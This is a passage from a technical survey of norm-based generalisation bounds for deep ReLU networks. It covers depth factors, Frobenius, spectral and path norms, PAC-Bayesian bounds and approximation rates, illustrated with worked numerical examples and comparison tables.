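Khintchine's inequality also improves the lower bound for smooth activations such as tanh. Maiale and colleagues' bound shrinks as 1/n, because their proof scales the inputs down until the activation is almost linear. Applying the inequality directly to one network, G·tanh(xⱼ) with norm product G, gives a lower bound that shrinks only as 1/√n.

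The product matters for classification with a margin too, and not only for the complexity of raw outputs. Take n inputs of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another, and give them any labels. Let w₊ be the sum of the inputs labelled plus and w₋ the sum of those labelled minus. The network

f(x) = σ(w₊·x) − σ(w₋·x)

outputs 1 on every plus and −1 on every minus. After we rescale both units to norm 1, the output weights have l1 norm at most √(2n), and extra layers can pass the two values upwards with weights of 1. A class whose norms multiply to G can therefore label about G²/2 such points in every way with a margin of 1. For B = 3 and three hidden layers, this is 3,280 points. A learner with only half that many examples has no distribution-free guarantee, even if it fits them all with margin 1.

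This example needs as many input dimensions as points. Neyshabur and colleagues consider the corners of a cube, where the dimension is only the logarithm of the number of points. They show that the number of examples must still grow at least as fast as √G, up to logarithmic factors, for every group norm. They conclude that limiting the overall norm of the weights, as weight decay does, cannot stop the required sample size from growing exponentially with depth.

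### Why layer-by-layer induction keeps a factor for depth

There is a good reason to hope that the explicit factor is avoidable. Golowich and colleagues consider networks with one unit per layer,

σ(wₖ·σ(… w₂·σ(w₁·x))),

where w₁ is a vector and the other weights are single numbers. If the norms multiply to at most G, these networks compute exactly the functions σ(w·x) with ‖w‖₂ ≤ G, however many layers they have. Their complexity is of order G/√n at every depth. A fully satisfactory theory should reproduce this.

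The bound also has no explicit depth factor when the inputs have low dimension. Every function in the mixed-norm class changes by at most Bᵏ⁺¹t when its input moves by t, which limits how varied these functions can be on a ball in d dimensions. Golowich and colleagues use this kind of argument to bound the complexity by a term of order G/n^(1/d), whatever the depth. With n = 60,000, n^(−1/d) is about 0.026 for d = 3 but 0.99 for images of 784 pixels, so the bound is useless for such images.

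In the general case, adding a layer with B = 1 can raise the complexity, as Neyshabur and colleagues show with an example on three data points. Suppose the units of some layer can produce either the outputs (1, 0, 1) or the outputs (0, 1, 1) on these points. For six of the eight patterns of random signs, a weighted sum of these vectors, with weights of l1 norm 1, can have an inner product of 2 with the signs. For the other two, where the first two signs are equal and the third differs, both vectors have an inner product of 0 with the signs. The average over the eight patterns is 1.5, and dividing by the three points gives a complexity of 12/24.

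Now add a ReLU layer. A unit with incoming weights ½ and −½ receives the sum (½, −½, 0), and the ReLU turns it into (½, 0, 0). This new vector scores ½ in the two patterns where the old ones scored 0, so the complexity rises to 13/24. (Neyshabur and colleagues print 13/16 and 12/16, but their definition divides by 3. The ratio of 13 to 12 is right.)

The example rules out proving by induction that complexity never increases if the layer below is treated as an arbitrary class. It does not prove that a real network's complexity grows at every layer. Adding another ReLU layer to these three points leaves the complexity at 13/24. An increase by a factor of 13/12 also could not recur at every layer indefinitely, because the total would eventually exceed the √k that the exponential-moment argument allows.

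Odd activations, for which peeling introduces no factor of 2, also avoid this increase. In the example, an activation that clips values to the range from −1 to 1 leaves (½, −½, 0) unchanged. This vector scores 0 in the two difficult patterns, and the complexity stays at 12/24. The ReLU raises the complexity by setting the negative entry to 0.

Recent general results still contain explicit depth factors. In their 2026 review, Jiao and colleagues use a factor of order √(k + ln d) for ReLU networks with l1 row bounds. Nakhleh and Nowak obtain a factor of at most about √k or k, depending on the setting, for their classes of unlimited width. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) avoids an explicit factor, but for a smaller set of networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The proof requires a bound on how steep any of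 these networks can be.

### When one layer is close to rank one

Golowich and colleagues remove the explicit depth factor for networks with bounded Frobenius norms. The idea is easiest to see when every layer is a diagonal matrix and the activation is the identity. A layer with two equal diagonal entries and Frobenius norm 1 has entries of 1/√2, so it multiplies both coordinates by about 0.71. Twenty such layers shrink them by a factor of about 1,000. To keep the output from becoming this small, nearly all the layers must have almost their whole norm in one entry, which makes them close to rank one.

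Let G be the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and S the product of their spectral norms. Each layer's ratio of Frobenius norm to spectral norm is at least 1, and the product of these ratios is G/S, so at least one of the first r layers has a ratio of at most (G/S)^(1/r). With G/S = 10 and r = 100, this bound is about 1.023. If that layer has spectral norm 1, the squares of its remaining singular values add up to at most 1.023² − 1, or about 0.047. For inputs of length at most 1, replacing the layer with its leading rank-one part then changes the network's output by at most about 0.22·S.

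A rank-one weight matrix reduces the output of the layers below it to a single number t. The network is then a shallow network that computes t, followed by a function of t alone. That function is Lipschitz however many layers it passes through. On a grid with spacing ε, a function approximating it only has to go up, go down or stay level at each step, so the logarithm of the number of approximating functions grows as 1/ε, regardless of depth. Composing these functions with the shallow network multiplies the bound by a factor of (ln n)^(3/2).

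The remaining choice is r. The shallow part has a complexity proportional to √(r/n), while the error from replacing a layer shrinks as √(ln(G/S)/r). Leaving logarithms aside, the two are equal at r = √n, where both are n^(−1/4). The resulting bound is of order

G · min{ n^(−1/4), √(k/n) },

again up to logarithms, including that of G/S. In exchange for removing k, the first term falls much more slowly with the number of examples. Halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

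Ignoring logarithmic factors, the first term is smaller only when k exceeds √n, or about 245 layers for 60,000 examples. Including the logarithmic factor in n raises the crossover to roughly 8,900 layers, even if G/S is small and the unstated constants are equal. The depth-free bound therefore does not improve on √k for ordinary networks. It does show that a sample size independent of both depth and width can be enough if G and G/S stay bounded.

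The condition on S is fairly natural. For inputs of length at most 1, the output cannot exceed S, so a network that reaches a margin of γ on any example has S ≥ γ. Therefore G/S is at most G/γ, which already appears in the margin bound.

The argument does not apply to the mixed-norm class. The 100 × 100 identity matrix has l1 row norms of 1, so a network can stack any number of such layers with B = 1. But this matrix has a Frobenius norm of 10 and a spectral norm of 1, so none of these layers is close to rank one.

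### Sellke's refinement

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, keeps the rate of 1/√n and replaces the number of layers with a sum that is often much smaller. The theorem applies to ReLU networks with one output, any widths, and limits on both the Frobenius and the spectral norm of each layer. Let qⱼ be the product of the first j spectral limits divided by the product of the first j Frobenius limits, with q₀ = 1. Then, for inputs of length at most 1,

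R(F) ≤ 15G · √(q₀ + q₁ + … + qₖ)/√n,

where G is now the product of the Frobenius limits. Each qⱼ is at most 1, so the sum never exceeds k + 1, and the bound is never worse than √k by more than a constant.

The proof applies the exponential-moment argument in stages. The bound from this argument must account for both the doublings and the random fluctuation of the best match with the signs. Flipping the sign of one example changes the match by at most twice the largest possible output, and for the first j layers that output is limited by the product of their spectral norms. When the spectral product is much smaller than the Frobenius product, the match fluctuates very little. The proof can then use a larger λ, so each doubling adds less to the bound.

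If each layer's spectral limit is half its Frobenius limit, the sum stays below 2 at every depth. A matrix with four equal singular values has this ratio. The constant of 15 would still make the bound about 21G/√n, which beats the earlier Frobenius theorem only beyond some 295 weight matrices. But most of the 15 comes from generous rounding. With exact constants and a separate stage for each layer, the same proof gives a factor of at most

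1 + √(2 ln 2) · (q₀ + q₁ + … + qₖ),

which is below 3.4 for any number of such layers. The earlier theorem already reaches that value with four weight matrices.

But the product G becomes very large in these networks. Their outputs, and hence their margins, are at most S, while G is 2ᵏ⁺¹ times S. With ten weight matrices, G/γ is at least 1,024, and the margin bound is vacuous for 60,000 examples. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* makes the same objection to Frobenius products in general. If every layer has spectral norm 1 and r equal singular values, the required sample size grows as r to the power of the number of layers.

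Suppose instead that G/S stays at 10 while the depth grows, with the ratio spread evenly over the layers. For 100 weight matrices, the sum is about 40 and its square root is 6.3, compared with √100 = 10. For 10,000 matrices, the square root is about 63, compared with 100. The square root therefore still grows in proportion to √k, but with a smaller constant. It also depends on which layers account for the ratio. If the first of the 100 layers accounts for the whole ratio of 10, the square root falls to 3.3, while a similar layer near the output leaves it close to 10.

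Sellke's method does not improve the guarantee for the mixed-norm class, because a network's output in that class can be as large as the product of norms, so the proof cannot use a smaller limit on the fluctuations.

### Bounds built on spectral norms

The product of the layers' spectral norms is never larger than the product of their Frobenius norms, and for deep networks it can be smaller by many orders of magnitude. But spectral norms alone do not remove the dependence on width, so bounds that use their product have to add another measure of each layer.

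Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, add the sum of the l2 norms of a layer's rows. Let aⱼ be this sum for layer j, divided by the layer's spectral norm. As Golowich and colleagues restate the result, the complexity is at most of order

S · (Σⱼ aⱼ^(2/3))^(3/2)/√n,

up to logarithms of n and the width. The ratio aⱼ is at least 1, so the factor multiplying S is at least (k+1)^(3/2). Even with S = 1, the bound is trivial once the depth reaches about n^(1/3), or 39 layers for 60,000 examples. Golowich and colleagues' rank-one argument removes this dependence as well, but if the Frobenius norms supply the control, the rate drops to n^(−1/8). Halving the bound then takes 256 times as many examples.

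PAC-Bayesian bounds start from a different idea. They add random noise to the trained weights and measure how far the resulting distribution is from one fixed before training. More noise brings the distributions closer together and lowers the bound, but the noise must leave the outputs nearly unchanged. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2018) require a change of less than γ/4 with probability at least one half. The effects of noise in the k+1 layers add up, so each layer can have only about 1/(k+1) of the total allowance. This puts a factor of (k+1)² inside the square root of their bound, next to the width H and the quantity

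Φ = S² · Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖²_F/‖Wⱼ‖²,

where ‖Wⱼ‖ is the spectral norm. The sum in Φ has k+1 terms of at least 1 each, so depth again enters as (k+1)^(3/2) or more, in addition to S.

Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the amount of noise vary between directions. A sensitivity matrix for each layer describes how strongly changes to that layer's weights affect the output, and the most sensitive directions get the least noise. When only K directions per layer matter, the expression inside the square root is (k+1)²KΦ, which has no explicit factor for width. Without such structure it is (k+1)²H²Φ, whereas the older bound has (k+1)²H ln((k+1)H)Φ. For ten layers of width 100, the new expression is about 14 times as large as the old one. Yi and colleagues' claim to match or improve on earlier bounds therefore depends on the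 structured cases, all of which keep the factor (k+1)².

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* weakens the dependence on the product of spectral norms. The proof splits the singular values of each weight matrix at a threshold. Few can lie above it, so that part of the matrix has low rank and few free parameters. The part below has a small Frobenius norm, which a norm-based argument can handle. An exponent p between 0 and 2, which can differ between layers and be chosen after training, sets the balance between the two parts. The required sample size grows with the product to the power 2p/(p+2), instead of its square. If the product is 10,000, this factor is 10,000 for p = 2, about 464 for p = 1 and 1 for p = 0.

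At p = 0, the bound depends on the number of parameters. A network with L = k+1 weight matrices of width H and rank r needs on the order of HrL² examples, up to logarithmic factors, compared with H²L² at full rank. In both cases, the number of examples grows only quadratically with depth. This is consistent with the lower bound on the product, because the construction with perpendicular inputs needs as many input dimensions as examples, and the rank-based bound grows with the input dimension. A related version replaces the spectral norms of the layers below each weight matrix with activation sizes measured on the training set. These are usually much smaller than the product of norms allows.

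The ranking of the bounds depends on the network. The following table compares them for networks with ten 100 × 100 weight matrices, each with spectral norm 1. Each table entry is the factor that multiplies 1/√n, without constants, logarithms or the margin. In the middle column, the matrices have perpendicular rows and all their entries are 0.1 or −0.1.

| Bound | Identity matrices | All entries ±0.1 | One non-zero entry, equal to 1 |
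|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed norms | 3 | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 |
| Frobenius norms | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | 3,200 | 3,200 | 32 |
| PAC-Bayesian, equal noise | 3,200 | 3,200 | 320 |
| PAC-Bayesian, Yi and colleagues without structure | 32,000 | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| Rank-based, p = 0 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 140 |

With 60,000 examples, √n is about 245, so a factor much above that gives no useful guarantee. The mixed-norm bound is by far the best for identity matrices, because each unit takes input from only one unit in the layer below. When each unit takes input from all 100, the l1 norm of each row is 10, and nine such layers multiply the bound by a billion. The spectral and rank-based bounds avoid such rapid growth, but their factors are still in the thousands for these matrices.

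## The path norm, which ignores rescaling

The bounds so far measure each layer separately and then multiply the results. Rescaling a ReLU unit can change this product even though the function stays the same. To avoid this, Neyshabur and colleagues introduced the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each path through the network and then adds up the products.

### Definition

A route leads from an input to the output along one edge per layer. The path norm is the sum of the absolute products of the weights along all routes. In matrix form it is

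|Wₖ₊₁| · |Wₖ| · … · |W₁| · **1**,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W, and **1** is a vector of ones. The mixed-norm class calls for a variant with l2 norms at the first layer. If aⱼ is the l2 norm of the weights entering first-layer unit j, the variant is

P = |Wₖ₊₁| · … · |W₂| · a.

In the three-unit example network, the first-layer norms are 1, 1 and 2, and the output weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.5. This gives P = 0.5·1 + 1·1 + 0.5·2 = 2.5, compared with 2·2 = 4 for the product of the largest unit norms. (The plain path norm is 2.7, because the row (0.6, 0.8) has l1 norm 1.4.)

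A network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 units has 784 billion routes, but the matrix form needs only one pass through the network, with each weight replaced by its absolute value.

Every route through a hidden unit uses exactly one edge into it and one edge out of it. If we multiply the unit's incoming weights by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, the two factors cancel on each of these routes, and the other routes don't change. Rescaling the third unit of the example shows the difference between the two measures:

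| Third row | Its output weight | Largest first-layer norm | l1 norm of output weights | Product | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (0, −2) | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| (0, −4) | 0.25 | 4 | 1.75 | 7 | 2.5 |
| (0, −200) | 0.005 | 200 | 1.505 | 301 | 2.5 |

### Equivalence with per-unit bounds

We could make any bound invariant by taking its smallest value over all rescalings, but *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) points out that this value may be hard to compute. For the product of layer norms, the smallest value is easy to compute because it equals P.

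To see that P never exceeds the product, let N₁ be the largest l2 row norm of the first layer and N₂, …, Nₖ₊₁ the largest l1 row norms of the later layers. No entry of a exceeds N₁. Each entry of |W₂|a is a weighted sum of the entries of a with total weight at most N₂, so it is at most N₁N₂. Repeating this step through the output layer gives P ≤ N₁N₂…Nₖ₊₁.

The bottom-up rescaling used earlier for weight decay makes P equal to the product of layer norms. *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) uses the same procedure, and also sets a unit's outgoing weights to zero if all its incoming weights are zero. Afterwards, every nonzero row has l2 norm 1 in the first layer and l1 norm 1 in later hidden layers, so both P and the product of layer norms equal the l1 norm of the output weights. Since rescaling does not change P, the original P was the smallest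 product that rescaling could achieve. *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) states this for networks that use the same lp norm in every layer, but the argument also works with l2 in the first layer and l1 in later layers.

Taking the minimum over all weights that compute a function f shows that its smallest path norm equals its smallest product of per-unit norms. The mixed-norm class whose layer bounds multiply to G therefore consists of exactly the functions that some network with P ≤ G computes. Its complexity bound carries over as

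R(F) ≤ P(√(2k ln 2) + 1)/√n

for inputs of l2 norm at most 1, where P is now the limit on the path norm. In the margin bound for trained ReLU networks, P can replace the measured product M, with no need to rescale the weights first. The sensitivity bound for the example network likewise falls from 4t to 2.5t.

The path norm can be much smaller than the product of the layer norms when the large weights in different layers lie on different paths. Suppose four separate chains of ReLUs run through three hidden layers to the output. Each chain has one weight of 10, in a different layer for each chain, and its other weights are 1. The layer norms are 10, 10, 10 and 13, so their product is 13,000, but the path norm is 4·10 = 40. In an extreme case, one hidden unit has an incoming weight of M and an outgoing weight of 0, while another has an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of M. The product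 is M², but the path norm and the function are both zero.

When the rows are already balanced, the path norm is no smaller than the product of the layers' norms. The two are equal in the earlier comparison of networks with ten 100 × 100 matrices whose entries are all ±0.1. The path norm also ignores signs, so paths that cancel each other still count in full. For example, σ(x) − σ(x) is zero but has path norm 2. Removing this dependence on the weights too requires taking the smallest path norm over all networks that compute the function, which is how *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) defines the path norm of a function.

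An l2 version, the square root of the sum of squared products over all routes, would fail for the same reason as the per-unit l2 bound. Copying a unit and averaging the copies would lower the norm without changing the function. The variant P avoids this because it applies the l2 norm only to the weights attached directly to the inputs.

### Networks without layers

A sum over routes also makes sense for a network in which some edges skip layers, as long as the edges form no cycles. Let k+1 be the number of edges on its longest route. Neyshabur and colleagues convert such a network into a layered one by lengthening the shorter routes. They replace an edge of weight w with two edges that pass through a new ReLU unit. The first has weight √|w|, and the second has the same size and the sign of w. A ReLU's output is never negative, so the new unit passes it on unchanged, and the path norm stays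 the same. If every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1 and the plain path norm is at most r, their bound is

R(F) ≤ 2ᵏ⁺¹ · r · √(ln(2d)/n).

The conversion needs a correction for edges that come straight from an input, because inputs can be negative. A direct edge computes f(x) = x with path norm 1. With a hidden layer and no biases, the smallest possible path norm is 2, achieved by σ(x) − σ(−x), because different units have to produce the slope on the two sides of zero. The claim that layered networks achieve the smallest path norm among all acyclic networks of a given depth is therefore correct for non-negative inputs, but for other inputs it can be off by a factor of up to 2.

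With this correction, the conversion also works for the l2 variant. For each unit, the l2 norm of the weights that reach it directly from the inputs is multiplied by the sum over all routes from that unit to the output. P is the sum of these products, and the complexity is at most 2P(√(2k ln 2) + 1)/√n.

### Why an optimal network never needs to share a unit

As noted for per-unit bounds, every function in the class has a representation of the same norm in which each hidden unit feeds only one other unit, so the hidden units and the output form a tree. The path norm makes the proof short. Working down from the output, we replace each hidden unit that has several outgoing edges with one copy per edge, and give each copy all the original incoming weights. Each old route corresponds to exactly one new route with the same weights, so neither the function nor the path norm changes. If the original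 network has the smallest possible path norm, so does the tree.

In the tree, three hidden layers of 100 units become layers of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 units. *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (2020) uses the same tree structure to define deep networks of infinite width.

The path norm does not favour networks that reuse features, which Neyshabur and colleagues regard as a weakness. It also does not favour sharing features between tasks, whereas weight decay does. Suppose ten outputs each need the same hidden unit, with an incoming norm of 1 and an output weight of 1. With ten separate copies, the sum of squared weights is 10·(1 + 1) = 20. With one shared unit, rescaled to have an incoming norm of z and output weights of 1/z, the sum is z² + 10/z², which has a minimum of 2√10 ≈ 6.3. The path norm, summed over the outputs, is 10 in both cases.

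Weight decay on a ReLU network with one hidden layer and several outputs amounts to penalising Σⱼ‖vⱼ‖₂‖wⱼ‖₂, where wⱼ and vⱼ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit j. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023) show in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* that this penalty favours solutions in which each unit contributes to every output. They expect the same effect in deep networks, since each layer is itself a shallow network with several outputs.

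This is a good reason to doubt the path norm as a training penalty when tasks have features in common, but a weaker objection to it as a measure of complexity. A network that shares units has the same path norm as its tree, so sharing neither lowers nor raises it. For a ReLU network with one output, P is also at most the product of the Frobenius norms, by the Cauchy-Schwarz argument used for weight decay. A network that reuses its features heavily therefore gets at least as good a guarantee from P as from the Frobenius norms. Networks that share units are a smaller set than all trees of the same norm, so they may generalise better than the bound implies, but the path norm cannot show whether they do.

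### Biases, skip connections and max pooling

The original definition of the path norm leaves out several components of practical image classifiers. Gonon and colleagues extend it to acyclic networks of ReLU units, linear units and pooling units, which output the largest (or, more generally, the j-th largest) of their inputs. Skip connections are extra edges in such a network. Average pooling is a linear unit with equal weights, and batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales a unit's values, is a linear unit with a bias once training is over. The extended definition does not cover attention.

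They handle biases by adding routes that start at a hidden or output unit and have that unit's bias as their first factor. Xu and Wang used the function 1 − σ(1 − x) − σ(−x − 1) to show that the product of norms fails when a network has biases. This function has two ordinary routes, two from hidden biases and one from the output bias, each of weight 1, so its path norm is 5. Xu and Wang's rescaling adds 99 to the function and leaves the product of norms unchanged, but it raises the path norm to 104.

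Max pooling required a new description of which routes are active. Without pooling, the output is a sum over routes. Each route contributes its input times the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is active, and zero otherwise. At a max-pooling unit, only the route from the largest input is active, and a fixed order settles ties. The path norm counts every route, active or not, so to compute it in one pass we have to replace each maximum with a sum. For example, the maximum of two inputs with weights of 1 has path norm 2, but a pass that kept the maximum would give 1.

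Peeling also had to change, because there are no layers to remove and the only constraint is on the network as a whole. Gonon and colleagues first normalise the incoming weights as described above, then peel off units one at a time, dealing with ReLU, linear and pooling units separately. Suppose the path norm is at most r, the input coordinates lie between −X and X with X ≥ 1, and the loss is L-Lipschitz in the vector of m outputs. Let q be the number of different kinds of pooling and s the largest number of inputs to a pooling unit, with s = 1 if there is none. The generalisation gap, averaged over training samples, is then at most

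(4LXr/√n) · √((k+1) ln((3+2q)s) + ln(dm(3+2q)/(1+q))).

Pooling units must have no bias. Biases elsewhere count as weights from one additional input, so d becomes d+1.

For a network with 784 inputs, one output, three hidden layers and no pooling or biases, the new bound multiplies LXr/√n by 13.9. The factor is 87 in the older bound for acyclic networks and 9.2 in the best l1 bound for layered networks, so the extra generality makes the new factor about 50% larger than the layered one. With 20 hidden layers, the new factor is 22 and the older acyclic one is 11 million. If one of three hidden layers takes maxima over windows of nine values, the new factor rises from 13.9 to 19.1.

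Pooling weakens the guarantee mainly by increasing r itself. A maximum over nine identical signals equals any one of them but has nine times the path norm, and this can happen again at every pooling layer. Gonon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and in the large image classifiers they measured, r was far too large for a useful guarantee.

*A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks* (E, Ma and Wang, 2019) gives an earlier bound for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. It multiplies the weight of each route by 3 for every ReLU the route passes through. If the resulting norm is at most Q and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the complexity is at most 3Q√(2 ln(2d)/n), whatever the depth and width.

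The number of blocks determines whether this improves on the toolkit's bound. One example is a network with a single signal of path norm 1 and ℓ blocks, each adding a route of weight 1/ℓ through one ReLU. Its plain path norm is (1 + 1/ℓ)^ℓ, which stays below 2.8, and its weighted path norm is (1 + 3/ℓ)^ℓ, which stays below 20.1. With ten blocks, 784 inputs and a 1-Lipschitz loss, the toolkit's bound on the gap is about 46/√n and the weighted norm's bound is about 317/√n. The weighted norm gives the smaller bound only beyond roughly 1,600 blocks.

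### Activations that are not homogeneous

For other activations, the path norm alone may control nothing. A logistic unit with zero incoming weights and an output weight of v contributes the constant v/2, but its path norm is zero however large v is. Li, Ma and Wu (2020), in *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms*, solve this for networks with one hidden layer by adding the routes that start at the hidden units:

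Σⱼ |vⱼ|(‖wⱼ‖₁ + |cⱼ| + 1),

where cⱼ is the bias of unit j. In the proof, they replace each activation with a small ReLU network that approximates it, then apply the ReLU bound to the combined network. If the norm is at most Q and the input coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most 2γQ√(2 ln(2d+2)/n). The constant γ depends on the activation and is 1 for the ReLU, 1.5 for the logistic sigmoid and 5 for tanh.

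This norm does change under rescaling. If the third unit of the example network used tanh, it would contribute 0.5·(2 + 1) = 1.5 with its original weights and 1·(1 + 1) = 2 after we halve its row and double its output weight. With tanh, this rescaling also changes the function. A ReLU unit computes the same function after rescaling, so we can make the extra term as small as we like by shrinking the output weights and enlarging the incoming ones.

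## Which functions a bounded norm allows

The bounds on the generalisation gap tighten as the norms shrink, but a class with very small norms contains only functions close to zero. A useful guarantee also requires the class to contain a good predictor. In their 2026 review, Jiao and colleagues split the excess loss of a trained network into three errors: the distance from the target to the best function in the class, the deviation of sample averages from expectations, and the training loss that the algorithm does not remove. Allowing larger norms brings the class closer to the target but lets sample averages deviate further.

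### The cost of a function

For ReLU networks with k hidden layers, let C be the mixed-norm class whose layer bounds have product 1. If the product is G instead, the class consists of the functions in C multiplied by G. Nakhleh and Nowak define the norm of a function f as the smallest G for which this class, extended to include limits of ever wider networks, contains f. This norm is at most the path norm of any network that computes f.

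This is a norm because C is a symmetric convex hull. If f has norm a and g has norm b, then (f + g)/(a + b) is a weighted average of f/a and g/b, so f + g has norm at most a + b. Doubling a function doubles its norm. Only the zero function has norm zero, because the functions in C are bounded on bounded inputs.

Weight decay gives a norm of this kind only for networks with one hidden layer. To double the output of a network with k+1 weight matrices, we can multiply each matrix by 2^(1/(k+1)), which multiplies the sum of squares by 2^(2/(k+1)). That factor is 2 for one hidden layer, 1.59 for two and 1.13 for ten. The product of the Frobenius norms does double, but when we combine two networks it can exceed the sum of their separate products. For example, placing two three-matrix networks side by side, with every matrix of Frobenius norm 1, gives matrices of norm √2 and a product of 2.83, while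 the separate products sum to 2. Nakhleh and Nowak cite a 2026 proof by Ongie and Parhi that the weight decay cost yields only a quasi-norm beyond one hidden layer, meaning that the triangle inequality holds only up to a constant factor.

### The absolute value function needs a budget of 2

The function |x| never changes faster than its input, yet no ReLU network whose l1 layer norms multiply to less than 2 can represent it. Jiao and colleagues take this result from Huster and colleagues. Adding depth does not help. Far from zero, a ReLU network with one input is a straight line on each side. Let p be its rise per unit of distance as x moves right, and q its rise per unit as x moves left. A first-layer ReLU with a weight of at most 1 is flat on one side, so |p| + |q| ≤ 1. Weighted sums with l1 norm at most 1 preserve this inequality, and so does another ReLU. For |x|, both p and q are 1,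 so the product of the norms must be at least 2. The network σ(x) + σ(−x) represents |x| with a product of exactly 2.

Smaller budgets leave an error that extra units cannot remove. With a budget of 1, for example, the function ⅓ + ⅓|x| comes within ⅓ of |x| on the interval from −1 to 1. A limit on the product of norms is therefore stricter than the same limit on the function's steepness.

### Approximation rates for smooth functions

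Jiao and colleagues ask how large a budget G is enough for every function of a given smoothness s on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ. For s = 1, these are the functions with values between −1 and 1 that change by at most t when no coordinate changes by more than t. Higher values of s put similar limits on higher derivatives. The networks have l1 bounds in every layer, with biases included. The largest error on the cube, for the hardest function of smoothness s, is

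- at most of order G^(−s/(d+1)), if the network is wide and deep enough;
- at least of order (G√k)^(−2s/(d−2s)), whatever the width, if d > 2s.

The constants depend on d and s. Both exponents also hold for the mixed-norm class. The l2 norm never exceeds the l1 norm, so this class contains all the networks in the construction, and its complexity bound differs only by factors that depend on d and k.

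The construction places a grid of spacing 1/N on the cube, approximates the target near each grid point by a Taylor polynomial, and blends the pieces with tent-shaped functions. There are (N+1)ᵈ pieces, and each tent has slope N, so the required norm bound grows as N^(d+1) while the error falls as N^(−s). The error therefore falls as the norm bound raised to the power −s/(d+1).

Evaluating the polynomials requires multiplication, which reduces to squaring because xy = 2((x+y)/2)² − 2(x/2)² − 2(y/2)². For x between 0 and 1, the square is an average over infinitely many ReLUs,

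x² = ∫₀¹ 2σ(x − b) db,

and m evenly spaced values of b approximate it to within 1/(2m²). The norm of this network is 3 for every m. An earlier construction by Yarotsky composes a sawtooth function with itself and reaches an error of 2^(−2(j+1)) with 2j layers. For an error of one in a million, it needs 18 layers of at most 19 units, while the integral needs 708 units in one layer. But Jiao and colleagues' bound on the norm of the sawtooth network is about 358, compared with 3. The network with far fewer units has the much larger norm.

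The lower bound comes from the same complexity bound that guarantees generalisation. For s = 1, the argument uses the distance from x to the nearest of n points scattered at random over the cube. This distance is zero at each of the points, but its average over the cube is of order n^(−1/d). For networks with budget G, the average over the points differs from the average over the cube by at most about G√k/√n. When d exceeds 2, this bound falls faster than n^(−1/d), so with enough points no network in the class can approximate the distance function closely. The two quantities are equal when n is about (G√k)^(2d/(d−2)), and the remaining error is then of order (G√k)^(−2/(d−2)).

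Networks with one hidden layer come close to this limit. Yang and Zhou proved a rate of G^(−2s/(d+3−2s)) for them in 2025, as quoted in *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations* (Li and Yang, 2026). Li and Yang also use the fact that functions with (d+3)/2 derivatives, in a suitable average sense, have finite norm with one hidden layer. For less smooth functions, Yang and Zhou's rate is better than that of the deep construction. Deeper ReLU networks also achieve it, since they can pass the hidden outputs upwards with weights of 1. The table gives the factor by which G must grow, at fixed depth, to halve the worst-case error under each rate.

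| Input dimension d | Smoothness s | Lower bound | One hidden layer | Deep construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 16 | 45 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 1 | 512 | 1,450 | 2.1 million |
| 20 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 38 |
| 100 | 1 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| 100 | 4 | 2,900 | 3,800 | 40 million |

The factor for one hidden layer is 2^(3/(2s)) times the lower bound, which is 2.8 times for s = 1 in every dimension. The rapid growth with d is therefore unavoidable for a class that must contain good approximations to all smooth functions. High smoothness compensates for this growth, but for 784-pixel images the finite-norm result applies only to functions with more than 393 derivatives.

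The constants are far less certain than the exponents. For d = 10, s = 1, ten hidden layers and a target error of 0.01, Jiao and colleagues' explicit lower bound for s = 1 shows that a budget below about 200 is not enough. Their construction needs about 10³², even after we tighten its error estimate using the fact that the tents sum to 1 at every point. Much of that size comes from the multiplication networks, whose norm bound is 216 for each of four successive rounds of multiplication.

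### What the rates mean for the number of examples

Jiao and colleagues balance approximation error against statistical error in regression with noisy observations of a smooth function. The squared approximation error is of order G^(−2s/(d+1)), and the statistical error is of order G/√n. The two match when G grows as n^((d+1)/(2d+4s+2)), and the expected squared error then falls as n^(−s/(d+2s+1)), up to a logarithmic factor.

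For d = 10 and s = 1, the rate is n^(−1/13), so halving the squared error takes 8,192 times as many examples. Putting Yang and Zhou's approximation rate into the same calculation gives n^(−2/15), which requires 181 times as many. The classical rate for this problem is n^(−1/6), which requires 64 times as many. According to the 2026 review, networks limited in size attain the classical rate, up to logarithmic factors. The norm-based analysis gives a slower rate but allows the number of weights to exceed the number of examples by any amount.

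Some applications, such as solving differential equations, also need accurate derivatives. Li and Yang measure the error in the function and its first derivatives together, for targets with a whole number s ≥ 2 of derivatives. For the largest error over the cube, their deep networks achieve an error of order G^(−(s−1)/(d+1)). Including the derivatives changes s to s − 1 in the exponent. With d = 10 and s = 2, halving this error takes a budget 2,048 times as large, compared with 45 times for the deep construction when only the function's values matter.

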